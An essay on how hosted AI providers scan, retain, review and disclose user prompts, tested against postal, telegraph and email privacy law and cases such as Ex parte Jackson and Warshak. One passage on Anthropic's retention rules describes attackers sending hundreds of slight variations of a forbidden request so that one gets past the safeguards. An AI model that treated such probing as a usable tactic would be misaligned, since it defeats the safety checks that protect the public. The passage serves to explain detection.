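# Is an AI provider a postal carrier, an email host or a support line? Monitoring of user content and the privacy analogies

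## What happens to a message sent to a hosted AI service

A hosted AI service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is an AI model that a company runs on its own servers and that people use over the internet. The company, called the provider, receives whatever the user types or uploads, in a form its computers can read. Besides answering messages, providers use software to check them for signs of fraud, hacking or weapons development. Their employees and contractors read some conversations, and they may train later models on what users wrote. They sometimes pass messages to the police.

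People usually judge a provider's monitoring of messages by comparing the provider to an older service. Some compare it to a postal carrier, which delivers letters without opening them. Others think of an email host, which stores messages and filters them for spam and viruses, or of a company that records its support calls and tells callers so at the start. The comparison matters because a user who thinks of a postal carrier expects that nobody will look at their messages, while a caller to a support line expects that somebody might listen. Each comparison needs to be checked against what providers do with a message.

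### The path of a prompt

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a letter from a hospital and attaches a photograph of it. The question and the photograph make up the prompt. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) includes files, images, audio, video and data from connected services in user content, along with typed text, so a prompt may well contain information about people who have never used the service.

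The user's browser encrypts the prompt before sending it, so the owner of a café's wireless network, or an internet company along the route, sees only scrambled data. A server at the other end decrypts the prompt. This server may not belong to the AI provider. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a service run by the network company Cloudflare decrypts requests to OpenAI's American and European addresses. The model then converts the text into numbers and computes a reply, one word or piece of a word at a time. On ordinary servers, it can do this only with readable text.

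Other software examines the prompt and the reply. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists hash-matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models. Hash-matching reduces a file to a short fingerprint and compares it with those of known illegal images. A blocklist catches particular words or addresses. A classifier estimates how likely a text is to belong to some category, such as threats of violence, and a reasoning model can assess a whole conversation against a written policy. These tools differ widely in how much of a text's meaning they extract, which bears on the dispute over whether automated scanning is a kind of reading. When the software finds a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat, and it bans accounts only for egregious behaviour.

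The provider then stores the message, often in more than one place. For customers who send prompts through its API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model), OpenAI distinguishes "application state", the data a feature needs to work for the customer, from "abuse monitoring logs", which OpenAI keeps to enforce its rules. These logs may hold prompts, replies and the classifiers' results.

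A person may then read the conversation. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. Companies also have people read and grade ordinary chats to improve their products. The same chats may be used to train a later model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) says the company first takes steps to reduce the personal information in them. Training is hard to undo. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* tells users that their data stays in models already trained on it, whatever they later delete or switch off.

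Finally, the text may leave the company. Contractors such as hosting firms, customer-service vendors and safety services routinely receive some of it. OpenAI also reserves the right to share personal data with authorities when the law requires it, to prevent fraud, to protect the safety of users or the public, and when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Most of these provisions allow disclosure without requiring it, so they are little guide to when a provider must report danger. Courts can also override a company's usual deletion rules. During the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep consumer and API content that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI complied while it fought the order, and users who had relied on deletion could not prevent their content from being kept.

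### The purposes of monitoring

Monitoring, meaning any examination of prompts and replies for a purpose other than producing the reply, thus covers several activities done for different reasons. European data protection law requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data, so OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) is more informative than its American counterpart. Under that policy, OpenAI produces replies and runs the checks that keep the service running and reliable on the basis of its contract with the user. Personalised advertising is based on consent. Training is based on "legitimate interests", a ground that lets a company use data without asking if its interests outweigh the effect on the person, who may object. Misuse detection is based on a legal obligation where one exists and otherwise on legitimate interests. Answering a valid police demand is a legal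 obligation.

Each of these uses needs its own justification. That a provider must look for stolen passwords in its traffic does not justify choosing advertisements based on what people confide. (OpenAI shows ads on its cheaper plans, while Anthropic keeps Claude free of them.) Yet published policies often don't separate the reasons for each use. Google (2026) gives a single list of purposes for Gemini, from providing and personalising its services to measuring performance and protecting the public, and adds that human reviewers look at some of the data "for these purposes". A user cannot tell from this whether someone reviewing a given chat is looking for abuse or rating the quality of an answer.

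### Consumer accounts

OpenAI trains on the chats of individual users unless they opt out. Anthropic may also train on chats unless the user opts out, according to a clause of its privacy policy reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic's help pages, however, refer to users who "allow" it to use their chats, which sounds as if users must opt in. Under the clause, Anthropic will still use conversations flagged by its safety systems and material sent in as feedback, even after an opt-out. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* lists improving its internal safety models as one use of the flagged chats.

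Google ties the choice about training on Gemini chats to the chat history. Users can keep new chats out of product improvement by turning off the setting that saves their Gemini activity. With it off, however, they can continue a conversation only within 72 hours, according to a reviewer in TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*. Someone working through a long medical or legal problem therefore has a strong practical reason to leave the setting on.

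Deletion, too, has limits, as the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (2025) show when set next to each other.

| Provider | When a user deletes a chat | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It leaves OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Content already de-identified and separated from the account; content that led to a ban; content that the law requires OpenAI to keep |
| Anthropic | It leaves the chat history at once and back-end storage within 30 days | Flagged chats for up to 2 years and their safety scores for up to 7; data attached to feedback for 5 years |
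| Google | It leaves the user's Gemini activity | Chats that human reviewers have read or annotated, for up to 3 years, stored apart from the account |

The safety scores in Anthropic's row are numerical classification results, not the conversations themselves. If the user permits training, Anthropic may also keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years, though it will not use a chat for future training once the user has deleted it. Temporary chats stay out of the visible history and have shorter retention periods. OpenAI may keep a copy of one for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

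OpenAI is the most specific of the three about human review. Authorised staff and contractors may look at a consumer's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these. OpenAI logs every access. Anthropic unlinks chats from the user's identity before anyone reviews them for model improvement, and limits that access to a small number of people who work on training. According to Google (2024), it also disconnected conversations from the user's account before reviewers saw them. This protection is only partial, because a letter from a hospital identifies the patient even without an email address attached.

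The companies seem to know this, since all three advise users to hold back some information. Google (2026) asks people not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. OpenAI asks for much the same on its help page. Anthropic recommends care with health records, bank details and passwords.

### Business accounts and zero retention

Companies that buy access get different terms. OpenAI does not train on business content from the API or workplace versions of ChatGPT by default, and it keeps abuse monitoring logs for the API for up to 30 days. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but keeps flagged material for the same two-year and seven-year periods as in consumer accounts. According to its competitor Proton, Google also does not use business prompts to train models outside the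 customer's own organisation without permission. These terms do not make an employee's chats private from the employer, since the administrator of an OpenAI business account may be able to open them.

Some business customers obtain zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises these customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor replies once it has processed a request, and that its staff cannot review them. The model still processes the text in readable form, and automated safety systems examine each exchange as it happens. OpenAI does keep images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because American law requires it to report apparent material of this kind.

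On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks cannot be detected from a single message. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and a system that deletes each request after answering it cannot detect the pattern. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can reach them only through a controlled path (after a flag, for example), and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

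Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept this, and both companies looked for a way to search across many messages without holding them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges and sends OpenAI a signal giving the type and severity of any problem, without the text. Anthropic followed with a comparable design, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, warnings go to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee needs to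 read anything.

Both companies keep control over the terms. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. In cases of severe risk, it also reserves the right to keep flagged content and have people read it. Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its strongest generally available models with zero retention until the new system is ready. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's real-time classifiers still run on all traffic, and it may change or end the arrangement.

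These contracts matter for the comparisons because they separate scanning, storage and human reading, which consumer accounts bundle together. A provider can scan every message without storing any, or have software search a month of stored messages that its staff cannot open. Showing that safety requires scanning therefore doesn't show that it requires the provider's employees to read messages.

### The wider picture

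In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026), a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, compared the policies, help pages and on-screen notices of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. All five providers trained on consumer chats by default and reserved the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini warned users about human review in the interface, where they would see the warning before typing. At least two of the others treated a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button as permission to use the entire conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. All five promised in some form not to sell user data. Christakis accepts those promises as genuine but points out that users still cannot tell which contractors see their chats, or under what safeguards.

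Christakis studied what companies reserve the right to do and did not audit what they do, so the study cannot show how often employees open conversations, which is probably what most users want to know. Christakis concludes that the landscape is one of "structural opacity" rather than abuse. The main proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, with no training, no advertising, short retention and very little human access. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis's shorter account for privacy professionals, argues that the technology for this exists, and cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Meta's system uses confidential computing, which keeps data inside protected hardware that the server's operator cannot look into. If that works at scale, a provider's ability to read prompts is a design choice rather than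 a necessary feature of hosted AI.

### How an argument from analogy works

The comparisons with the post, email and support lines are arguments from analogy, and when someone spells them out they have the same steps:

1. A familiar service owes its users a certain duty.
2. It owes them that duty because of some feature of the service.
3. A hosted AI service has the same feature.
4. Its provider therefore owes users the same duty, unless some further difference cancels it.

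The second step matters most, and people tend to skip it. Two services can be alike in many ways without sharing the one feature that matters. For example, a cloakroom attendant should stay out of coat pockets, most obviously because nobody needs to open a pocket to hang up a coat. A tailor mending the lining does have to reach inside, so the duty that rests on that reason lapses. But the tailor still has a separate duty not to copy a letter found in the pocket, because the customer handed over the coat only for a repair.

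Christakis compares chatbots with search engines, which have collected and stored people's questions for decades. Both services process what people type on distant servers, keep it, and may use it for advertising, so much of the law on search applies directly to chatbots. They differ in how much people disclose. Someone who types a couple of symptoms into a search box reveals a topic, whereas someone who tells a chatbot about the same symptoms may add how frightened they are, what they have kept from their spouse and why they cannot afford a specialist. This difference does not release chatbot providers from the duties that search engines owe, and if anything it is a reason to ask more of them.

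A company's duties usually depend on the answers to three questions. The first is who the message is addressed to. A company may ordinarily read a letter addressed to it, but needs a justification to read one it merely carries or stores for someone else. The user with the hospital letter is clearly not writing to OpenAI's staff, yet the answer comes from OpenAI's machine, and the analogies differ in how they account for this.

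The model needs the text of a prompt to reply to it. This does not establish that a classifier, a reviewer or a training run also needs the text, so the need has to be shown separately for each step in handling the prompt. The zero-retention contracts show that a provider can serve some customers while keeping almost nothing.

The third question is what the provider may do with the content afterwards, and it stays open even when the first two have clear answers in the provider's favour. A patient addresses a doctor directly, and the doctor needs the details, but neither fact entitles the doctor to sell the notes or pass them round the office. Retention, training, advertising and disclosure to the authorities each need their own justification.

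## The postal carrier and the sealed letter

Of the three comparisons, the one with the post leads to the strictest conclusion, which is that a provider should not look at prompts at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A sender entrusts a carrier with a message meant for someone else.
2. The carrier can deliver the message without knowing what it contains.
3. A carrier that does not need to look must not look, and the sender may expect that it doesn't.
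4. An AI provider handles prompts as a carrier handles letters, so it must not look at them either.

American law protects letters about as strongly as this argument suggests, but the judges and legislators who created that protection did so for their own reasons and allowed exceptions.

### Why the law protects a sealed letter

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Jackson* (1878). In February 1877, Orlando Jackson mailed a lottery circular in an envelope to a man in Gloversville, New York, though federal law barred such circulars from the mail. Anthony Comstock, a special agent of the post office, arrested dozens of lottery dealers, including Jackson, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ex parte Jackson*. A court fined Jackson $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid. Jackson then asked the Supreme Court to release him, arguing that Congress had no power to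 keep this kind of letter out of the mail.

The Court upheld the ban but limited how officials could enforce it. Justice Stephen Field wrote that they may open a sealed letter only with the kind of warrant they would need to search for papers in someone's home. Without one, they may examine only its "outward form and weight". He reasoned that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects people's papers wherever those papers are. Someone who seals a letter closes it to inspection, and mailing it does not change that. Field considered this right far more important than transporting the mail.

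This reasoning depends on the letter remaining one of the sender's private papers and on the sender having sealed it, not on whether the carrier needs the content. An AI provider's need for the content therefore doesn't defeat the comparison by itself, at least if users have done something equivalent to sealing an envelope.

The law professor Anuj Desai, in *Wiretapping before the wires*, points out that Field's passage on sealed letters was dicta, meaning remarks the Court did not need to decide the case. Desai argues that Field was writing into the Constitution a rule that Congress had already put into postal law, notably in the Post Office Act of 1792, and that a century of practice had made customary. On this account, the secrecy of letters began as a decision about what kind of institution the post office should be. If that is right, a legislature or a court has to extend the rule before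 it covers a new service that resembles the post.

Congress still keeps this rule in section 404(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 39—Postal Service*, which requires the Postal Service to offer at least one class of mail for letters "sealed against inspection". Nobody may open a domestic letter of that class without a search warrant or the addressee's permission, except a postal employee looking for a delivery address. *Can the President Read Your Mail?* (Desai, 2010) argues that "letter" here means correspondence and excludes parcels, even those sent first class. Desai thinks the distinction makes sense because private correspondence protects freedom of thought in a way that private shipping of goods does not.

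### What a postal carrier may see

The protection covers only what the sender has closed. In *Jackson*, the Court allowed officials to inspect newspapers, pamphlets and other printed matter that senders had purposely left open. A postcard is open in the same sense, since anyone who sorts it can read it. Yet Thomas Cooley, a judge and the author of a well-known treatise on constitutional law, mentions in *Inviolability of Telegraphic Correspondence* (1879) that Congress forbade postmasters to show postcards to other people. Even within the post, then, permission to see a message did not include permission to share it.

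The post office may also refuse to carry items such as explosives, poisons and, in Jackson's day, lottery circulars, but it may not open sealed letters to look for them. Field expected officials to get their evidence from the people who received the letters, agents who had posted them, or others who knew the facts. Officials could also act when a forbidden item was in plain view.

Officials' power to open mail in an emergency is disputed. In a 2007 letter, which appears in the R Street Institute's *Yes, the government can open your mail without a warrant*, the Justice Department listed three grounds for opening mail without a warrant: emergencies, such as a leaking or vibrating package; border crossings; and certain foreign intelligence searches. Desai accepts the emergency exception for parcels but finds no such exception in the statute on letters, though officials may hold a letter while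 they apply for a warrant. At the border, customs officers with reasonable cause may search some heavier first-class mail for contraband, but they need a warrant or consent to read any correspondence inside.

Undeliverable letters are treated similarly. A postal employee may open one, and presumably has to read some of it, but only to find out where to send it. An employee who also noted down the sender's debts would be outside the exception, even though they had opened the letter lawfully.

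The outside of an envelope has much weaker protection. In 1972, customs agents suspected Dennis Choate of smuggling cocaine and asked the postal service for a "mail cover", a record of what is written on the outside of someone's mail. For about a month, postal workers noted the senders, return addresses and postmarks on Choate's incoming mail. The agents said they wanted to identify a supplier in South America. They used the envelopes to find Choate's bank and two credit card companies, and the government eventually charged him with tax evasion.

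In *United States v. Choate*, the trial judge threw out the mail cover evidence, holding that people who write a return address on an envelope reasonably expect the post office to use it only for postal purposes, mechanically and without keeping records. The appeals court reversed. Cummings (1978) wrote for the majority that the senders had knowingly exposed the information to postal employees, so nobody could reasonably expect it to stay private. In dissent, Judge Hufstedler noted that a month of envelopes can reveal a person's bank, creditors, friends, and religious and political ties. Mail covers were fairly common, with 4,528 others in effect during 1972. A USPS (2006) procedure for law enforcement limits the use of information from mail covers to protecting national security, finding fugitives, gathering evidence of crime and identifying property subject to forfeiture.

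A hosted AI service's closest equivalent to the outside of an envelope is its record of who used it, when and how much. A classifier's result for a prompt is different, because software has to examine the text to produce it. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing reports the type and severity of a problem without the words, so it reveals less than an opened letter but more than the outside of a sealed one.

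### Where a prompt stops resembling a letter

The postal model fits one part of a prompt's journey well, the trip from the user's browser to the server. The internet companies that move the encrypted text are carriers in the full sense, because the message is for someone else and they can deliver it without reading it.

The postal analogy fits poorly once the prompt arrives, because the provider's own model answers it instead of the provider passing it on to another person. Andrew Winkler, in an article on text messages, argues that the sender of a letter loses any legitimate expectation of privacy in its content once it reaches the intended recipient. If the provider counts as the recipient, a prompt on its server is a delivered letter, and the rule on sealed mail no longer protects it. Users who object that they were writing to a machine, not to the company's staff, concede that the provider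 is more than a carrier.

A postal carrier can deliver a letter without opening it, but a model has to process the text of a prompt to answer it. Confidential computing may let a provider run the model without being able to see that text. On ordinary servers, the company can read the prompt even if no one else can. It also usually keeps a copy that someone could demand later, whereas a postal carrier keeps nothing after delivering a letter.

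Field's way of enforcing the mail bans also works less well for chatbots. The man in Gloversville could have taken Jackson's circular to the authorities. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a computer attack, nobody else receives the conversation, and the victim may not find out until the attack happens. A provider that never examined prompts would therefore have fewer outside sources of evidence than the post office had. This is a real argument for some automated scanning for dangerous requests.

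The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, nevertheless applies the law of letters to chat logs and says the government must get a warrant to demand them. Its main argument is that the logs reveal so much. People use chatbots to test ideas they might not admit to anyone, and a single thread can contain what they would once have put in a diary. This is close to Desai's reason for protecting letters, and it applies whether or not the provider needs the text or keeps a copy.

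However, the EFF's argument applies to the police, not the provider. The Fourth Amendment limits the government, which in the postal cases included the carrier. A private company does not violate it by reading its customers' prompts for its own purposes. Someone can accept the EFF's whole argument about warrants and still think OpenAI may have its staff review flagged chats.

### The telegraph clerk

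The telegraph is a harder and more useful case, because it was a private business in the United States and its clerks had to read customers' messages to send them. A customer handed the text to a clerk, who sent it along the wire to a second clerk, who wrote it down. Clerks sometimes changed the wording by mistake. In one case in *The Law of Telegraphs and Telegrams* (1865), an operator misread an order for "two hand bouquets" as two hundred, and a Philadelphia florist bought the flowers to fill it.

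That article, published in the *American Law Register*, warned lawyers not to press analogies too far in so new a subject. It then gave arguments for and against treating a telegraph company as a carrier. The company takes possession of no goods, so it may not be one. But a letter is only a vehicle for the information in it, so a company that carries the information without the paper is arguably a carrier too. Courts considered the question mainly to decide who should pay for mistakes. Secrecy turned out to be a separate and more bitterly contested question.

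According to Cooley, telegraph companies kept the original of each message sent and a copy of the reply, chiefly to defend themselves if a customer accused them of an error. State legislatures imposed severe penalties on operators who disclosed what they had read. People disputed whether a court or a legislative committee could force a company to hand over the messages it kept. The dispute became prominent after the contested presidential election of 1876, when the House Judiciary Committee concluded that Congress could demand any or all of the messages a company held. According to *The Legal Status of Telegrams*, a newspaper comment of the time, the companies answered that telegrams were as inviolable as letters.

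Cooley sided with the companies. He argued that the government kept letters secret so that families, friends and business partners could write to each other freely, not to win customers for the post office. This reason applies equally to a letter in the mail, a letter in a desk and a telegram. Legislatures had encouraged the telegraph, even letting companies build lines across private land against the owner's will, and people in business could no longer manage without it. Cooley argued that the state, having ordered operators to keep messages secret, could not then force operators to disclose them, because a court order exposes a private message as much as a clerk's gossip does.

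Cooley thought the company's copy did not change this, because the company held it for a limited purpose. He compared the company to a servant left in temporary charge of an employer's letters and diaries, and asked why a court that could make the operator produce telegrams could not also make the servant produce the diaries.

He also saw a danger peculiar to telegrams, that a stranger reading one later might easily misunderstand it. Long messages were expensive, so customers left out every word they could spare, and many used private codes to hide their meaning from the clerks. Prompts carry a comparable risk, since a request for a threatening letter may come from a novelist, and a reviewer who sees one flagged exchange may not know that.

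The main objection to Cooley was that secrecy would shelter criminals. He quoted a judge named King, who feared that the messages of "the traitor, the murderer, the robber and the swindler" would be forever out of reach. Cooley agreed but replied that the mail already sheltered such people, because nobody could find criminals' letters without exposing far more innocent ones. The objection would succeed, he wrote, only if officials could pick out the criminals' messages by intuition and pass over the rest. Providers now say that their classifiers do something like this. If so, part of Cooley's reply is weaker, though classifiers still have to process innocent messages and they make mistakes.

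### How the courts answered

The courts mostly rejected Cooley's position. In St. Louis, a grand jury demanded all the telegrams that certain named people had sent or received over fifteen months. The local manager of Western Union refused to search for them, and a judge jailed him for contempt. On appeal, Judge Henry of the Missouri Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Brown* (1880) that telegrams had no special protection from court orders. He reasoned that the government ran the post and had passed criminal laws to protect letters, but had no part in the telegraph business, and that judges could not extend the postal laws to cover it. Missouri law punished telegraph employees for revealing messages but made an exception for courts. Henry added that the argument from the post would also protect parcels sent by express companies, which he evidently thought absurd. If telegrams had become as important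 as letters, he said, the legislature could protect them.

Even so, Henry released the manager. The order gave no date, title or subject for any message, and obeying it might have exposed confidences between spouses or between clients and their lawyers. He wrote that a search through all of someone's papers in the hope that one proves useful could "be contemplated only with horror". The EFF makes much the same complaint about orders that require a technology company to search its whole database for anyone who typed a certain phrase.

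A federal court was less strict in 1894. Prosecutors investigating a railroad strike demanded telegrams between a number of people, and Judge Morrow upheld the demand in *In re Storror*. He wrote that the courts had "certainly not adopted" Cooley's view. The strikers had probably used the telegrams to carry out their plans, so he accepted a looser description of them than Henry would have.

Officials kept asking for the copies as long as they existed. In 1935 and 1936, a Senate committee under Hugo Black obtained copies of millions of telegrams with the help of the Federal Communications Commission, according to *New Deal Mass Surveillance*. The press and Congress reacted angrily when they found out, and courts then limited the committee's powers. A telegraph company that kept copies only to settle complaints about errors had unintentionally created an archive for investigators. AI providers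 that store prompts to catch abuse risk doing the same.

### What follows from the clerk's duty

Cooley lost on whether courts could demand telegrams, but neither Henry nor Morrow suggested that clerks could freely use or disclose them. The Missouri law that Henry applied made it a crime for telegraph employees to reveal messages outside court. The California law that Morrow quoted also punished anyone who disclosed another person's telegram without permission or a court order. Because clerks had to read every message, these laws are the best historical support for the claim that needing to read a message doesn't by itself license other uses of it.

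It supports a principle, however, without proving that the principle already binds AI companies. The clerks' duty was firmest where legislatures had created it. Cooley quotes another judge, Redfield, who thought that the secrecy of telegrams rested mainly on an "honorary understanding" between the company and its customers, and that customers could not sue over a breach unless they had lost money. Cooley doubted this where a statute required secrecy, but his doubt relied on the statute. The trial judge in Choate's case tried to read a similar limit on use into the Constitution and was reversed on appeal.

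Under this principle, users of hosted AI still have privacy to lose, even though the provider's computers must process their prompts. The common argument that this processing leaves them no privacy would apply equally to every message a telegraph company sent.

Chatbot users are less able to keep a secret from the provider than telegram senders were to keep one from the operator. A telegraph operator could transmit a coded message without understanding it, but a model has to work with the meaning, so a user who disguised the facts of an illness would get a worse answer about it. Chatbot users therefore depend more on the provider's restraint than telegram senders did on the operator's.

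The telegraph comparison is weaker on misuse. Cooley cites an Indiana ruling that an operator could not refuse a message even if the sender had an immoral purpose, just as a postmaster could not hold back a letter. That rule suits someone who passes on other people's words, but an AI provider's model writes new words at the user's request. If those words explain how to make a poison, the provider has supplied the explanation. The provider therefore has a reason to check requests and replies for serious danger, which the postmaster and the telegraph operator did not have.

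## The email host and its scanning of stored messages

Telegraph companies kept copies of messages to protect themselves. An email host, such as Gmail or Outlook, keeps them because its customers want to find them again, and its software goes through every message to sort it, index it for searching and hold back spam. This makes the host a closer relative of the AI provider than the post office was. The argument from email runs as follows:

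1. A host stores private messages, and its software has to process them to run the service.
2. Users accept this because it helps them and because nobody reads their mail in the course of it.
3. In accepting it, they do not agree that the host may read their mail generally or use it for something else.
4. An AI provider also stores private messages and processes them to run its service, so its users accept automated checks but not general reading.

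The argument allows more monitoring than the postal one because it permits automated scanning. But it is unclear what counts as scanning "to run the service". Email hosts have used their access to stop spam, find images of child abuse, choose advertisements and, in one case, catch an employee who had leaked the company's software. People accepted some of these uses and fought others.

### The Warshak case

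In October 2004, federal investigators asked NuVox, an email host, to start keeping copies of all messages to and from Steven Warshak, a businessman they suspected of fraud. NuVox normally deleted his mail once he had downloaded it, so the copies would not otherwise have existed. The government then obtained about 27,000 emails with a subpoena and a court order but no warrant, and Warshak found out in May 2006.

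He challenged the seizure in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for four states in the Midwest and South. The judges held that the government had needed a warrant, but they refused to overturn the convictions on this ground because the agents had relied in good faith on a statute. They wrote that an email host is the "functional equivalent" of a post office or a telephone company. Dozens of mail handlers could open a letter and an operator could listen to a call, yet the Supreme Court protected both from the government.

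The government had pointed out in an earlier round of the case that NuVox's contract let the company access its customers' emails. The contract allowed this only to operate and protect the service. The judges replied that telephone companies, too, once had a right to listen in when they needed to protect their equipment against illegal use, and that hotel guests keep their privacy even though maids come in to change the towels.

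However, the judges left open the possibility that a contract could make an expectation of privacy unreasonable, for example if a host declared that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' emails. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come much closer to such a declaration than NuVox did, since they tell users that software checks their chats and that people may read some of them. A user's lawyer could answer that telephone companies also checked for abuse. This answer works for flagged chats, but it is much weaker when staff grade ordinary conversations, because grading does not protect the service from abuse.

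Defence lawyers already apply *Warshak* to chatbots. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue that a prompt is content in the same sense as Warshak's emails. They cite *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on phone location data, as further support, but warn that neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court for their region has settled the question.

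### The Stored Communications Act

*Warshak* limits only the government. Congress had already regulated email hosts in 1986 through the Stored Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as the chapter *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*. The Act covers "electronic communication services," which let people send and receive messages, and "remote computing services," which offer the public computer storage or processing. An email host usually provides both.

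The Act makes it a crime to break into a communication service and read stored messages, but exempts conduct that the service's provider authorises. A host that reads its own customers' stored mail therefore does not commit this crime. However, a host that serves the public may not knowingly disclose the contents to anyone else unless one of the Act's exceptions applies.

The exceptions are broad. A host may disclose a message with the consent of its sender or recipient, or when disclosure is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the host's own rights or property. It may send reports of child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. In an emergency, it may disclose messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the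 disclosure cannot wait. The Act permits these disclosures but does not require them. *§2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications or Records*, as reproduced by PolicyRisk, requires the Attorney General to tell Congress each year how many accounts were the source of emergency disclosures to the Justice Department.

Another exception lets a host tell the police about an apparent crime if it obtained the message "inadvertently". This covers a technician who notices a ransom note while repairing a corrupted inbox, but arguably not a company that runs a classifier over every message to look for ransom notes, which would need to rely on a different exception.

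Under the 1986 Act, the rules for government access to the contents of messages depend partly on how old the messages are. The government needs a warrant for messages that a communication service has held in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for those held by a remote computing service, it can also use a subpoena or a court order. The *Warshak* judges held this part of the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government take emails without a warrant, and technology companies now commonly insist on one. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose a single rule requiring a warrant for all content. Both are former federal prosecutors, and Salgado later ran Google's law enforcement team.

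### What email hosts did with their access

Spam filtering has drawn few objections. The filter inspects mail from strangers for the recipient's benefit, and the recipient can check the spam folder for missing messages.

Email hosts examine what their own customers send and store to find known child abuse images. They use PhotoDNA, a form of hash-matching that Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed in 2009. Its fingerprints still match after an image is resized or slightly edited. American law does not require hosts to search, but they must report apparent child abuse material to NCMEC once they know of it. The method reveals very little about innocent customers, because an image such as a holiday photograph does not match.

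Courts have disagreed about whether the police need a warrant to view matched images. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images attached to a man's email, and Google reported them without an employee opening them. An investigator then viewed them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states held that he had needed one, because he learned more from viewing the images than from the match. Two other appeals courts had allowed the police to view images without a warrant in similar cases.

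A list of fingerprints cannot find new images, so a company needs a classifier that judges what a picture shows. In 2022, the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. His phone backed the picture up to Google, whose software flagged it. Google closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. Matching against known images could not have caused this mistake, because the picture was new.

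The longest fight over scanning was about advertising. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it paid for the free storage with ads that software chose by scanning the text of emails, so a message about a hiking trip might appear beside an ad for boots. Google stressed that no person read the mail. Users eventually sued, as did people who had never had a Gmail account but had written to someone with one. Google answered with an analogy, arguing that someone who writes to a business colleague cannot be surprised if the colleague's assistant opens the letter.

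Lucy Koh, a federal trial judge in California, refused to dismiss the main case in September 2013. The Wiretap Act has an exception for what a provider does in the ordinary course of its business, and Koh read it as covering scans that help deliver email, but not scans used to choose ads. She also found that Google had not clearly told users about this use in its terms. In March 2014, however, she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a group, since some users might have learned of the scanning elsewhere and accepted it.

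People without Gmail accounts brought another case in 2015. Koh rejected the first proposed settlement in March 2017, and that June Google announced it would stop using the content of consumer Gmail to personalise ads. Google said the change would bring free accounts into line with paid business accounts. It continued scanning for spam and malicious software. No court ruled after a trial that the advertising scans were illegal. Koh's distinction is still useful because it separates two purposes that the same software can serve in a single scan of a message.

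In 2012, a Microsoft employee leaked unreleased Windows software to a blogger in France who used Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's investigators searched the blogger's account, found messages from the employee and later took the case to the FBI. The search became public in court papers in March 2014, after Microsoft had run advertisements mocking Google for going through people's mail.

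The search was probably lawful. The Stored Communications Act exempts access that the provider authorises, and Microsoft's terms let it look at content to protect its property. The company added that courts do not issue warrants for someone to search their own premises. Critics objected that Microsoft had been the victim, the investigator and the judge in its own case. Microsoft responded by promising to have a former judge review any such search. About a week later, its general counsel, Brad Smith, announced that when Microsoft suspected theft of its own property, it would refer the matter to the police instead of inspecting customers' private content. An AI provider faces a similar temptation to inspect private content when it suspects a competitor of collecting its chatbot's answers to train a rival model.

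### Whether the Act covers prompts

Unlike an email, a prompt may involve no second person. Salgado and Pell, in a passage quoted in Pfefferkorn's *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* (2026), argue that information can be an electronic communication "even if there is no second party or communicant". Congress knew in 1986 that people would upload data for their own use, to store it or have a computer process it. On this reading, a prompt is the content of a communication, just as an email is.

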